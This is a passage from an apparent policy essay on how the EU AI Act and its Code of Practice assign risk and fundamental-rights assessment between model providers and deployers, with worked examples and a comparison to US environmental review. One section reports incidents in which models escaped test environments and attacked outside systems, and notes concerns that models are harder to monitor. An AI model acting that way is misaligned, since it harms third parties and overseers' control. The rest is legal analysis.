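The first examples of how to apply the Code had a similar emphasis. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the safety chapter. The framework's stated aim is to address potential catastrophic risks. METR says the sample may not fully follow the Code and isn't necessarily the one METR considers ideal, but a company that copied it would start with the dangers on the short list.

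Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether providers search more widely than this. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, compares the reports to the AI Office with system cards, which developers publish about new models. But a signatory has to publish only a summary of its report, and only "as necessary". The full report must describe how the provider searched for other risks. This lets the AI Office see how much analysis a company gave to discrimination, but the people whom discrimination might harm usually can't.

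### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to penalise providers under these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order it off the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

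The first cases concern models that did harm while their developers were testing them. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

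According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The incidents fall under two of the named risks, cyber offence and loss of control, so the short list had directed attention to the right dangers. Listing these risks did not prevent the incidents, and the Commission has not yet said whether the companies' assessments were at fault.

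These cases also show a problem with testing before release. To learn what a model can do, testers need to give it tools and push it to its limits, sometimes with few safeguards. A model that can attack real computers may do so during the test meant to measure that ability. Testers therefore also need to assess the safety of the test itself, including whether the test machines can reach the internet.

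EU law may not require developers to assess a model's risks during development. The Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. Constantin (2026) also describes this dispute in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code is clearer than the Act. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout development, with lighter tests along the way, and to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. If the Act doesn't cover testing, a company could break that promise without breaking the law.

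The Commission also has difficulty checking what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign and research groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers note that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself. The experts who led the drafting had asked in 2025 for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, and for better pay and faster hiring to attract people who could do such work.

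## The EU's fundamental rights assessment by deployers

Under the Code of Practice, a model's provider can drop a risk to people's rights from its assessment if it decides the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. Article 27 of the AI Act also requires some organisations that use AI to make their own assessment, called a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

### Who must assess, and what they must cover

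Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It covers only systems used in certain listed areas, such as education, recruitment, public benefits, policing and asylum, and it excludes critical infrastructure. In those areas, public bodies such as ministries and town councils must carry out a FRIA, as must private organisations that provide public services such as schooling or social housing. Banks and insurers must also do so if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance.

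Most private employers that use AI to choose between job applicants don't have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), although the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. CECU, a Spanish consumer organisation, criticises this limited scope in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025).

Before it first uses the system, the deployer must describe:

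1. the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if the harm happens, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer needs the provider's help with the risks and the oversight. The provider's instructions must warn of foreseeable misuse and state the system's accuracy and its performance for particular groups. The Act sets no minimum probability for a risk to count.

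In similar cases, the deployer can reuse an earlier FRIA or rely on an assessment the provider has made. A town that installs the same tool in a second office could save a lot of work this way, but it might carry over assumptions about claimants that are wrong there. If any of the six items changes, the deployer has to update its answers.

The deployer sends the result of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products obey EU rules. The deployer doesn't have to wait for a reply, and Article 27 doesn't oblige it to give up a system it finds dangerous. This makes a FRIA weaker than a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Where a DPIA already meets some of the FRIA's requirements, the FRIA adds to it.

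Deployers were due to start these assessments in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act this year and postponed the duty to 2 December 2027. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that the delay pleased banks, although since August they have had to tell customers when they are using a chatbot.

### The draft template

The Act leaves the form of the FRIA to the AI Office, which published a draft template on 16 November 2026. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the six items in Article 27, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights helped with them. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the template on one of their own systems. These trials should show more clearly than written comments which questions deployers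 can't answer. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and will be able to fill it in online.

An explanatory notice, also a draft, covers which deployers must make a FRIA, when they must make it, and how their duty relates to the provider's. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The deployer then adds what the provider could not know about where the system is used and the people it affects. In the example of the imaginary benefits office, the provider is the supplier of the letter-sorting tool, and the office may have no contract with the AI company that developed the underlying model.

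Article 27 doesn't require deployers to consult the people affected. CECU wants those people to take an active part in the assessment. The AI Office could encourage this with a question in the template, but the template can't make it a legal duty.

### Rating each right separately

After describing the risks, the deployer must judge how serious they are, but Article 27 provides no method for this. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers one to researchers applying for EU funding for projects that use AI. The European Commission's research department published the note in May with a warning that it isn't official guidance. It may still have some practical effect, because under its checklist ethics reviewers should ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one.

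*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method in which the researcher rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, how many people are exposed to it and how hard it is to repair. The researcher doesn't convert the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

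Averaging risk ratings across rights could hide a grave harm. Suppose the benefits office rates the risk to nine rights as low, but the risk to the right to social assistance as very high, because a family could lose its home over a lost letter. If low counts as 1 and very high as 4, the average is 1.3, which a manager would read as "low". If the office then adds ten more rights that the tool hardly affects, the average falls to 1.15, so a longer list makes the tool look safer. This scoring also treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from high to very high, which nobody has measured. Low risk to other rights, such as freedom of religion, also does not reduce the harm to the family.

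A deployer that needs a single result could report its worst rating instead of the average. When ratings are in words, though, two assessors can disagree about what "high" means, as the Berkeley researchers' ratings of news headlines showed, and it is harder to compare two suppliers without a total. I would still use words, since a manager who has to read ten ratings will at least see the bad one.

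Public bodies can already practise with similar tools. In October the Catalan data protection authority released a free program that scores each affected right on four levels of risk (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

### LoanLens, from start to finish

Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues use numbers in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* and publish a complete example. The example is LoanLens, an invented system that a staff member at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo helped design. A bank already has software that scores loan applicants from their repayment history, income, spending and wealth, and it adds a chatbot built on an outside company's language model. The loan officer sees the score, asks the chatbot about the applicant's documents, and makes the decision. The officer can override the score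 but must explain why.

The bank first describes the system, which is high-risk because it affects who can get credit. It affects loan applicants, especially young people with little credit history, and might be biased against foreigners, women and disabled people.

Next, the bank answers a questionnaire, and each section receives a score from 1 (low risk) to 10. A few answers stop the assessment, such as that nobody controls the quality of the input data. The bank then scores the possible harm to each right. The last column below marks the answers for which the bank would need information from the model's maker, judging by the questions and the reasons given for the scores.

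| Part of the assessment | Result | Depends on the model's maker? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, legal category, people affected | High-risk | No |
| Deployment process | 7.5 | Partly: the systemic risks of the model |
| Input data and fairness | 2.4 | Yes: what the model learned from, and who checked it |
| Explainability and transparency | 1.2 | Partly: how the model reaches its answers |
| Performance | 4.0 | No: the bank can test this itself |
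| Human oversight | 1.0 | No |
| Monitoring and maintenance | 2.5 | Partly: whether anyone can correct a fault inside the model |
| Ownership and control (scored only after launch) | 10 | Probably: an outside company owns the model |
| How bad a wrong refusal would be | 6 to 10, depending on the right | No |
| Effort needed to put it right | 2 for every right | No |
| Likelihood of harm | 1 for every right | Partly: poor training data should raise it |

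The six sections scored before launch average 3.1 out of 10, or 31%. For human dignity, Cosentini and colleagues rate a wrongly refused loan at 10 out of 10, the worst possible. The rest is arithmetic:

- Severity is the average of the harm and the effort needed to put it right: (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6.
- Multiplying by the likelihood gives 6 × 1 = 6, out of a possible 100.
- The final score is 30% of the questionnaire result plus 70% of that figure: 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.5%.

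A score below 50% passes. Between 50% and 75% the bank has to reduce the risk, and at 75% or more it can't go ahead as planned. All nine rights the bank considered score between 12.1% and 13.5%, so LoanLens passes. After launch, the bank adds the software's measured accuracy and the section on ownership, and the scores rise to between 16.5% and 18.6%.

Cosentini and colleagues keep the rights separate, as Mantelero does, but their formula averages scores within each right. If the bank judged a grave injury to dignity almost certain and raised its likelihood from 1 to 9, the final score would be 47.1% and LoanLens would still pass. The researchers admit that their weights and thresholds are arbitrary and only a starting point. They also require the bank to explain any section that scores 75% or more, so a careful reader would at least notice the score of 7.5 for deployment.

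The result depends mostly on the low likelihood, which is based on the expectation that loan officers will catch mistakes. The scoring software need only be 80% accurate, so it could be wrong about 200 of every 1,000 applicants. Officers would have to notice nearly all of those errors for harm to be as rare as a score of 1 implies. The nine rights also leave out non-discrimination, even though the first step named women, foreigners and disabled people as groups at risk.

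Information from the model's maker hardly affects the result. A bank that receives no guarantee about the training data can choose any score from 2 to 10 for that question. Even if the whole section on data had scored 10, the result for dignity would have risen only from 13.5% to 17.3%. A bank that can't find out what it needs to know should report that as a separate finding, with the date on which it asked the maker, because averaging the scores would otherwise hide the gap.

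### What organisations assessed before they had to

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on 38 interviews that FRA held between summer 2024 and early 2025 with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviews covered the use of AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public.

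None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some tested for bias, and FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in a similar study in 2020. But one employer that measured bias by gender and age changed nothing as a result, and one provider said it had not written guidelines because too few customers had shown interest in rights.

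The deployers tended to overlook the right most closely connected with their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in employment the right to work, nobody in law enforcement the presumption of innocence, and nobody in public benefits the right to social security. One deployer of a system that tests children's reading said that parents received a letter describing its analyses as "completely objective". There was no formal way to complain about the results.

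Many relied on human oversight to prevent harm, as the imaginary bank does. FRA warns that people may trust a system's output too readily. One of its interviewees, who works on a system for social insurance, said that a person makes the decision but might just press the button and accept what the AI suggests.

An expert who assesses AI systems for clients told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that his organisation's questionnaire covers about 50 rights. To save time, the organisation first establishes what the system does and where it is used, then drops the rights that aren't relevant. A deployer can narrow the list this way, but the developer of a general-purpose model would have to keep nearly all 50.

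The study is too small to show how common these gaps are. The interviews also took place before there was a template or a duty to use one, so they describe the starting point and can't show whether FRIAs will work. They do suggest that a template should name the rights that matter in each field, because people given a blank box would probably write "data protection".

### Does the benefits office have to make one?

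The office is a public body, so it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) if its letter-sorting tool is high-risk. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, cut or withdraw those benefits. A tool that only puts letters in order does none of these things.

Even if a system is in a listed area, its provider may treat it as not high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions, an exception FRA calls the "filter". For example, it may only perform a narrow procedural task, and the Act's recitals mention sorting incoming documents into categories. The provider makes this judgement itself, though it must register the system in an EU database. FRA found that people sometimes classified the same system differently, and it wants the filter read narrowly. A system can't use the filter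 if it profiles people, which a tool that searches letters for signs of poverty or illness arguably does. But this restriction applies only if the tool is in a listed area.

The office probably doesn't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, although leaving a letter about an eviction unopened could do as much damage as deciding a claim wrongly. It would probably still need a data protection impact assessment, because the letters contain sensitive information about people in difficulty.

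Now suppose the supplier adds a function that estimates whether each writer qualifies for a benefit, and clerks want to use it in their decisions. From December 2027, the office would have to complete a FRIA before they do. It could describe its claimants and their languages, plan to have a clerk read a weekly sample of low-ranked letters, and set up a telephone line for complaints. It would have to ask the supplier how accurate the estimates are for people writing in their second language. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is designed mainly for public authorities in this position and divides the work into five phases.

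### A clerk ranks job applicants with a chatbot

The same office advertises a job and receives 200 applications. It has an ordinary chatbot, which it bought to help staff draft letters. A clerk who is short of time pastes in the CVs and asks it for the best twenty, without the manager's knowledge.

Suppose an office clerk uses a chatbot to rank job applicants. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, but a system's status depends on its intended purpose. If the provider advertises the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude recruitment, ranking applicants would count as an intended use under the Commission's draft guidelines. The chatbot would then be high-risk, and from December 2027 the office should complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before the clerk starts. If the provider does exclude recruitment, the clerk has changed the chatbot's purpose.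 The office might then take on the provider's duties, and would probably have to complete a FRIA as well.

The office could dispute this if the clerk had used a private account against its rules, because a deployer is someone who uses a system under their own authority. A furniture shop wouldn't need a FRIA even if its manager had openly planned the use, because it is a private employer that provides no public service.

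The law probably covers the clerk in the public office, but the assessment is unlikely to happen. It is due before a system is deployed, and nobody in the office has decided to deploy one. The duty to update an earlier assessment doesn't help either, because a chatbot for drafting letters probably didn't need one.

Other laws apply whether or not anyone carries out a FRIA. The office is responsible for the applicants' personal data, which the clerk has sent to an outside company. A woman whom the chatbot ranked low because of her sex could rely on discrimination law, but she would first have to find out that a chatbot had ranked her.

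The office could reduce the problem by listing the general-purpose tools its staff can open and regularly asking staff, without threat of punishment, what they use each one for. The chatbot's provider may learn of the use sooner if its logs show customers pasting in CVs and asking for a ranking, but Article 27 doesn't require the provider to tell the office.

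## Dividing the assessment between provider and deployer

A chatbot's provider may see in its logs that customers are using it to rank job applicants, while the manager of an office where this happens doesn't know. The manager could find out within an hour who applied and who was turned down, which the provider can't. Several lawyers and researchers therefore want the provider to assess the model and the deployer to assess its own use, but they disagree about where the division should fall.

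### The argument for a split

The argument has three premises:

1. The provider knows the model and sees patterns across its customers.
2. The deployer knows the setting and the people.
3. Neither can make the whole assessment alone.

The provider and deployer should therefore each assess the part they know, but this conclusion depends on a fourth premise, that what one learns reaches the other in a form it can use.

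The provider knows more about the model than anyone else, since it chose the training data and can run tests that outsiders can't. But Rane points out that even a system's makers often can't tell why it behaved as it did. Whether the provider sees patterns across customers depends on where the model runs. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a customer service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safeguards and its own information. In such a setup, customers' requests may never reach the company that made the model.

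A deployer has access to the facts about its setting, but it often learns much less than it could. Its managers, for example, may not know what their own staff do with a chatbot.

The claim that neither the provider nor the deployer can assess impact alone has exceptions on both sides. A provider can discover by itself that its model gives instructions for making a nerve agent. The British benefits department tested BART on the kind of letters it handles without help from Facebook AI. The claim is most convincing for model weaknesses that matter only to certain people in certain places.

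In *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, a legal opinion on the draft Act, Lawrence-Archer (2023) illustrates this with pairs of uses for the same kind of system. A system that estimates people's problem-solving skill could set a player's starting level in an online game, or sort applicants for government jobs. A route planner could steer a farm vehicle or a self-driving ambulance, and a chatbot could help with a wedding speech or talk to someone in a mental health crisis. He concludes that only the deployer can judge the effect of the context. His examples suggest otherwise, because he could tell the harmless uses from the serious ones without deploying anything. A provider can do this rough sorting too, but it can't tell how a particular clinic will respond when the chatbot misses a sign of danger.

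The fourth premise is the weakest. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user may never hear of a risk that someone else built into a system. Companies keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' work fits together, and appear only when someone uses the result. A duty to share information helps only when a company is withholding what it knows.

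Information can also lose value as it passes between companies. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines a company that must explain each of its system's predictions but can't probe the models it bought from others. It has to build its explanation from its suppliers' explanations, and the result becomes less reliable as the chain grows longer.

### How EU lawmakers moved the line

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. Mozilla (2022) warned that anyone who adapted such a model to a specific purpose, or trained it further on their own data, would take on all the duties of a provider. A small software firm would then have been responsible for a model it could not inspect.

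In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on providers of "foundation models". Before releasing a model, a provider would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to document the risks it couldn't remove and give downstream companies usable instructions. These duties would have applied whether the provider sold access to the model, built it into a product or gave it away.

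The practical advantages of a duty on the model are that there are few providers, regulators can find them, and the duty takes effect before anyone depends on the model. But Raman and colleagues found that even a test of a model's effect on rights has to begin from a concrete field of use, so a provider that must reduce risks to rights still has to choose some uses to test. Lawrence-Archer thought that making providers predict every effect of a general-purpose system on rights would be "completely unrealistic". The Parliament's text required less, because it covered only foreseeable risks.

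The Parliament also wanted deployers to assess nearly every high-risk system. Deployers would have had to consult representatives of the people affected, allow six weeks for replies, and give up the system if they couldn't plan how to reduce the risks. The Parliament's version therefore already divided the assessment, with strong duties for both providers and deployers.

The final Act kept the duty to assess a model's wider risks only for the few models with systemic risk, and it narrowed the deployers' duty to Article 27. Buchynskyi (2026) notes in his master's thesis, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment as Human Rights Protection Tool*, that the Act borrows its structure from EU product law, which centres on the manufacturer. He adds that the Act's list of penalties doesn't explicitly cover a deployer that ignores Article 27.

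### What the AI Act already passes down the chain

The Act divides its duties among the companies in the chain, and Teichmann, in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes these as tiered obligations. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, so that they can understand what it can and can't do and meet their own duties under the Act. The documentation must cover, among other things, the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the provider's rules on acceptable use, and the type and origin of the training data. The required minimum doesn't include error rates for particular languages or groups of people.

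This documentation goes to the company that builds the system, not to the deployer. If that system is high-risk, its provider must write instructions for the deployer, who uses them in its own assessment. The imaginary benefits office would learn what the AI company knows about its model only if the supplier passed it on. If the letter-sorting tool isn't high-risk, these rules don't require the supplier to write such instructions.

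Under Article 25, someone other than the original provider becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on it or substantially modify it. The same happens if they change the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. An office that turned its letter-writing chatbot into a tool for deciding claims would therefore have to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and test the system as a manufacturer would.

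The original provider then has to cooperate and give the new provider the information and technical access it can reasonably expect. But the original provider doesn't have to hand over the documentation if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Such a ban may discourage careless customers, and those who ignore it take on a provider's duties without the documents they need to carry them out.

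A company that only fine-tunes a model seldom takes on the duties of the model's maker. The Commission suggested in its July 2025 guidelines that a company should take them on when its extra training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model, and few customers use nearly that much.

Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, argues that the Act fixes providers' duties for the whole EU but sets only a minimum for public bodies that deploy AI. On this reading, a national government could require its benefits offices to assess letter-sorting tools, even though Article 27 probably doesn't. It couldn't require the AI company to tell those offices more than the Act does.

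### Three other places to draw the line

Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should focus on AI's uses and their consequences, because rules about a technique encourage people to switch to another. They give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. They would allow rules about the technology itself only if rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and caused by the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. A requirement that image generators refuse to make sexual images of real people might meet these conditions.

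They also want regulators to look at the whole "risk chain", meaning the sequence of steps that leads to a harm. For a biological weapon, the chain runs from someone's intention through an idea, a genome on a computer and a living organism to its release. Regulators would take three steps:

1. They find what makes each stage difficult now, such as the need for a laboratory or rare materials.
2. They ask which existing laws rely on that difficulty.
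3. They ask whether AI removes it, by merging several stages into one, by finding a way round controlled materials, or by making the work faster and cheaper.

Wang and colleagues work through only the biological case, but the method can also be applied to the benefits office. Before the office bought its tool, a clerk eventually opened every letter. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, but an appeals procedure that depends on letters may rely on it. An assessor who asked what protects claimants now would notice the problem without knowing anything about the model. But every use has its own chain, and a regulator can't draw the chain for a use it hasn't heard of. Wang and colleagues don't excuse providers from responsibility, because a few companies control the models everyone else depends on.

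A provider could instead assess certain classes of use, clear them, and forbid the rest by contract. Companies already do a weak version of this through usage rules that forbid some uses and allow everything else. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes related measures a government could impose, such as requiring providers to limit how far customers can retrain a model, or to refuse access to a customer that has previously modified one unlawfully.

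If the provider approved only certain classes of use, the assessor would have a known use to work with. But a class broad enough to be practical would be too broad to assess well. "Sorting incoming letters", for example, covers both parcel complaints and eviction notices. The provider would also have to forbid many useful things only because it hadn't tested them yet, while its competitors might allow them.

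Rane proposes a new review whenever someone wants to use a vetted model for a purpose its makers didn't test it for. Her example is a tool that its makers developed to help with bail decisions and later sold for sentencing. Journalists spent months reconstructing how it worked before they could show that its results were racially biased. A review would have required the data beforehand and opened the new use to public debate.

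This rule suits the bail tool because the tool had one original purpose. But nearly every use of a general-purpose model is new, so reviewing each one would be impossible. The rule would need a threshold, such as requiring a review only when a new use affects someone's income, home, liberty or health. Rane also doesn't settle who would carry out the review.

The proposals differ most in how they would treat a use that nobody foresaw. For example, a clerk might ask a model whether two claimants write so alike that they must share a home. Clearance by class would forbid this use, but the clerk might not read the contract that forbids it. A fresh review would catch it if the clerk told someone. A duty on the model would rely on the model's general safeguards, which probably wouldn't stop a request that looks like a harmless comparison of two letters.

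### Two stages in American environmental review

A two-stage assessment begins with a general study of a model or programme, then adds a specific study of each use or project that relies on it. American environmental law has used this arrangement for decades. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, including permits for private projects. An agency can first write an environmental impact statement for a whole programme, as the Bureau of Land Management did for solar power across several western states. The statement for each solar farm can then refer back to the general one and concentrate on the site.

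Since 2023, a section of the law published on govinfo as *Programmatic environmental document* has set how long an agency may rely on such a statement without reviewing it again. The agency can do so for five years, unless substantial new circumstances or information bear on how serious the harm is. After five years, it has to re-evaluate the analysis and its underlying assumptions. The rule covers only statements that people could challenge in court.

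Programme-wide statements can also cover harm that no single project statement would show. Bryant (2006), in *NEPA Compliance in Fisheries Management*, describes a dispute over fishing for cod, pollock and other groundfish off Alaska. A federal court found the fisheries agency's review too narrow because the agency had not analysed the combined effects of its fishing plans. The court ordered a study of how the plans as a whole affected the North Pacific ecosystem, which the agency published five years later.

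In 2025 the Supreme Court limited which effects an environmental review must cover. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. As the law firm Pillsbury explains, a lower court had overturned the federal approval because the review hadn't properly covered the extra oil drilling in the basin and the refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It held that the National Environmental Policy Act did not require the agency to consider the effects of projects "separate in time or place" from the railway (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*), even if the agency could foresee them.

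Five justices signed the main opinion and three agreed only with the result, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the three on the narrower ground that the agency had no power to reject the railway because of what others did with the oil. Kranz and Perls (2025) add in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that an agency need not analyse effects outside its control, and that courts must now give agencies substantial deference. The ruling leaves open how far an agency may study such effects if it chooses to, a question raised in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Holds That Agencies Have Substantial Discretion*.

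### Where the comparison breaks

Read literally, the Supreme Court's rule would excuse a model provider from considering almost any effect of deployment, because every deployment is separate from the model's release in time and place, and another organisation carries it out. But the provider often has more control than the railway's regulator, which couldn't tell refineries what to do. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it, restrict it or cut a customer off. Control is a sensible test to borrow, as long as it covers what the provider can do both before and after release.

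The comparison is also weak because the two cases differ in who does the work. A federal agency often writes both the programme statement and the project statements, or at least has to approve the projects. The AI company doesn't approve the benefits office's plans and may not know that the office exists. The company also has no defined programme, whereas an agency planning solar farms knows roughly what one looks like and which land is available.

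Five years would be far too long to rely on an assessment of a model, because a provider may replace the model several times in that period. A deployer should stop relying on the assessment when the model changes, whatever the date. The American exception for new circumstances suits AI better than the time limit does. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) similarly recommends updating an assessment after a material change of model, provider or context.

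Finally, environmental statements are public and people can challenge them in court, whereas the public usually sees at most a summary of a provider's assessment. American environmental review has weaknesses too. NEPA doesn't require an agency to choose the less harmful option, and the White House office that oversaw the system has withdrawn its 2014 guidance on programme-wide reviews (CEQ 2014).

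### The benefits office in two stages

If the EU adopted a two-stage scheme that covered the benefits office, the AI company would assess its model and publish the result. The supplier would use that result to assess the letter-sorting tool, and the office would assess its own use of the tool. The table shows who would answer each question.

| Question | Who answers it | What they need from others |
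|---|---|---|
| Which languages does the model read badly? | AI company | Nothing |
| How often does the tool rank an urgent letter low? | Supplier, using sample letters | Notice when the model changes |
| Is that also true of this town's letters? | Office, using its own letters | The supplier's test method |
| What happens to a family whose letter waits a month? | Office | Nothing |
| Do clerks still open the low-ranked letters? | Office, after launch | Nothing |
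| Why did the tool rank this letter low? | Nobody, reliably | An explanation from inside the model |
| Do the same people lose out in every town? | Nobody | Results from all the other offices |
| What else do the staff use the model for? | Nobody, unless the office asks them | Honest answers from staff |

Even when each party answers its questions, the answers may not fit together. The AI company would probably test its model language by language, and might report that it reads French almost perfectly and Somali less well. The office's difficulty is with people who write French as a second language, with unusual grammar and words borrowed from other languages. The company's result is accurate but doesn't measure how well the model reads their writing. The office would have to notice the gap and ask the supplier, who would have to ask the AI company. A good scheme would require each of them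 to answer or state in writing that it doesn't know.

The office could close much of this gap by running the tool on 200 old letters whose outcomes it knows, half of them from people writing in a second language, and checking where the tool ranks them. This would take a few days of a clerk's time, and the office would learn more from it than from any of the AI company's documents. The office would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, which it can do only if the supplier reports the change. The assessment should therefore record which model the tool uses and how the office could stop using the tool.

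Explaining why the tool ranked a letter low is harder, because the supplier can't look inside a model it rents. The office can instead have a person reread any letter that a claimant complains about.

### Effects that no single office can see

Suppose the office receives 400 urgent letters a year, 40 of them from people writing in a second language. The tool wrongly ranks 10% of those 40 letters low, compared with 5% of the rest. Even if clerks eventually read every letter and count the mistakes, they will find about four among the 40, when a fair tool would have made about two. Roughly one office in seven would see four or more from a fair tool by chance, so a sensible manager would not draw any conclusion from the count.

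With 500 such offices, there would be 20,000 of these letters and about 2,000 mistakes instead of 1,000. Chance could not explain the difference, but nobody would have the figures for all the offices, so the two-stage scheme would fail in this case even if every office did its part perfectly.

A shared model can also cause different deployers to make the same mistakes. Suppose a woman applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five wrongly reject her is one in 100,000. If all five use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so five separate assessments would not reveal the added risk.

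Someone therefore has to add up the results. The supplier could do it for offices that use its tool, and the AI company could do it for several suppliers if it has their records. A regulator could do it for everyone if deployers reported their mistakes in the same form. Authorities will receive deployers' assessments under Article 27, but these are forecasts made before use, and a tool that only sorts letters probably won't need an assessment. The Alaskan fishing case suggests that a combined study is unlikely unless a court or a law requires it, and that it may take years.

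Dependence on a few companies is another combined effect. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that Article 27 doesn't require an assessment of every cloud contract or partnership with a model company. One office's choice of supplier matters little by itself, but if a thousand offices depend on the same model, a bad update affects them all in the same week.

### Small deployers, published models and trade secrets

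A village council with six employees won't have anyone who can test a language model. The EU AI Act lets it reuse an assessment of a similar case, but this helps only if somebody has written a good one. An association of towns could assess a tool for all its members, adding a stage between the provider's assessment and each town's. If 300 towns each paid €20,000 for a full assessment, they would spend €6 million. One shared assessment for €200,000, plus €3,000 in each town to check local conditions, would cost €1.1 million. Busy towns might skip the local check, so the shared assessment should end with a short list of questions that only the town can answer.

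Once a provider has published its model for anyone to download, it has no contract with most of the people using it. It can't tell them about a fault or stop them from using the model for something dangerous. The Act exempts providers of many free and open-source models from documenting them for downstream companies, unless the models carry systemic risk. Wang and colleagues add that such models cross borders easily, so a company in one country may adapt a model whose training broke another country's law.

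A downloaded model does have advantages for deployers. It doesn't change unless they change it, and anyone can test it without the maker's permission. An independent laboratory could write the general assessment that the maker didn't write, and a university could check it. In this respect the British benefits department was better off with BART than it would have been with a rented model. The maker of a published model could still release its test results and a list of untested uses alongside the model.

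Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding information than it appears, because most of what a benefits office needs isn't secret in any useful sense. It needs error rates by group, the date of the last change, and known faults. Some facts about training data and safeguards are sensitive, and the Act protects confidential business information when providers share documentation. Rane suggests giving such material to trusted independent testers under secure conditions. The testers could then publish their conclusion without the details, although the deployer would have to trust their judgement on a question it may not have asked.

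### Responsibility moved by contract

A provider that controls the contract can also try to shift the whole assessment onto its customers by forbidding every high-risk use while advertising the model widely. Any customer who breaks the rule then legally becomes the provider. This can work because whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, but the Commission's draft guidelines would disregard a ban that the provider's own sales material contradicts. Under the draft guidelines, the law firm Arthur Cox explains, neither providers nor deployers can avoid high-risk status by adding a human reviewer.

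A ban should count for less if the provider can see customers breaking it. A company that runs its model on its own computers could search a sample of requests for lists of CVs and ask the customers who sent them what they are doing. Software sorted the messages in the study of ChatGPT use, so the company need not read every conversation. If it finds a banned use and does nothing, it can hardly claim that the use was outside its intentions. The Commission said it was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain (European Commission), which could settle some of these questions.

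### Agents that choose their actions as they run

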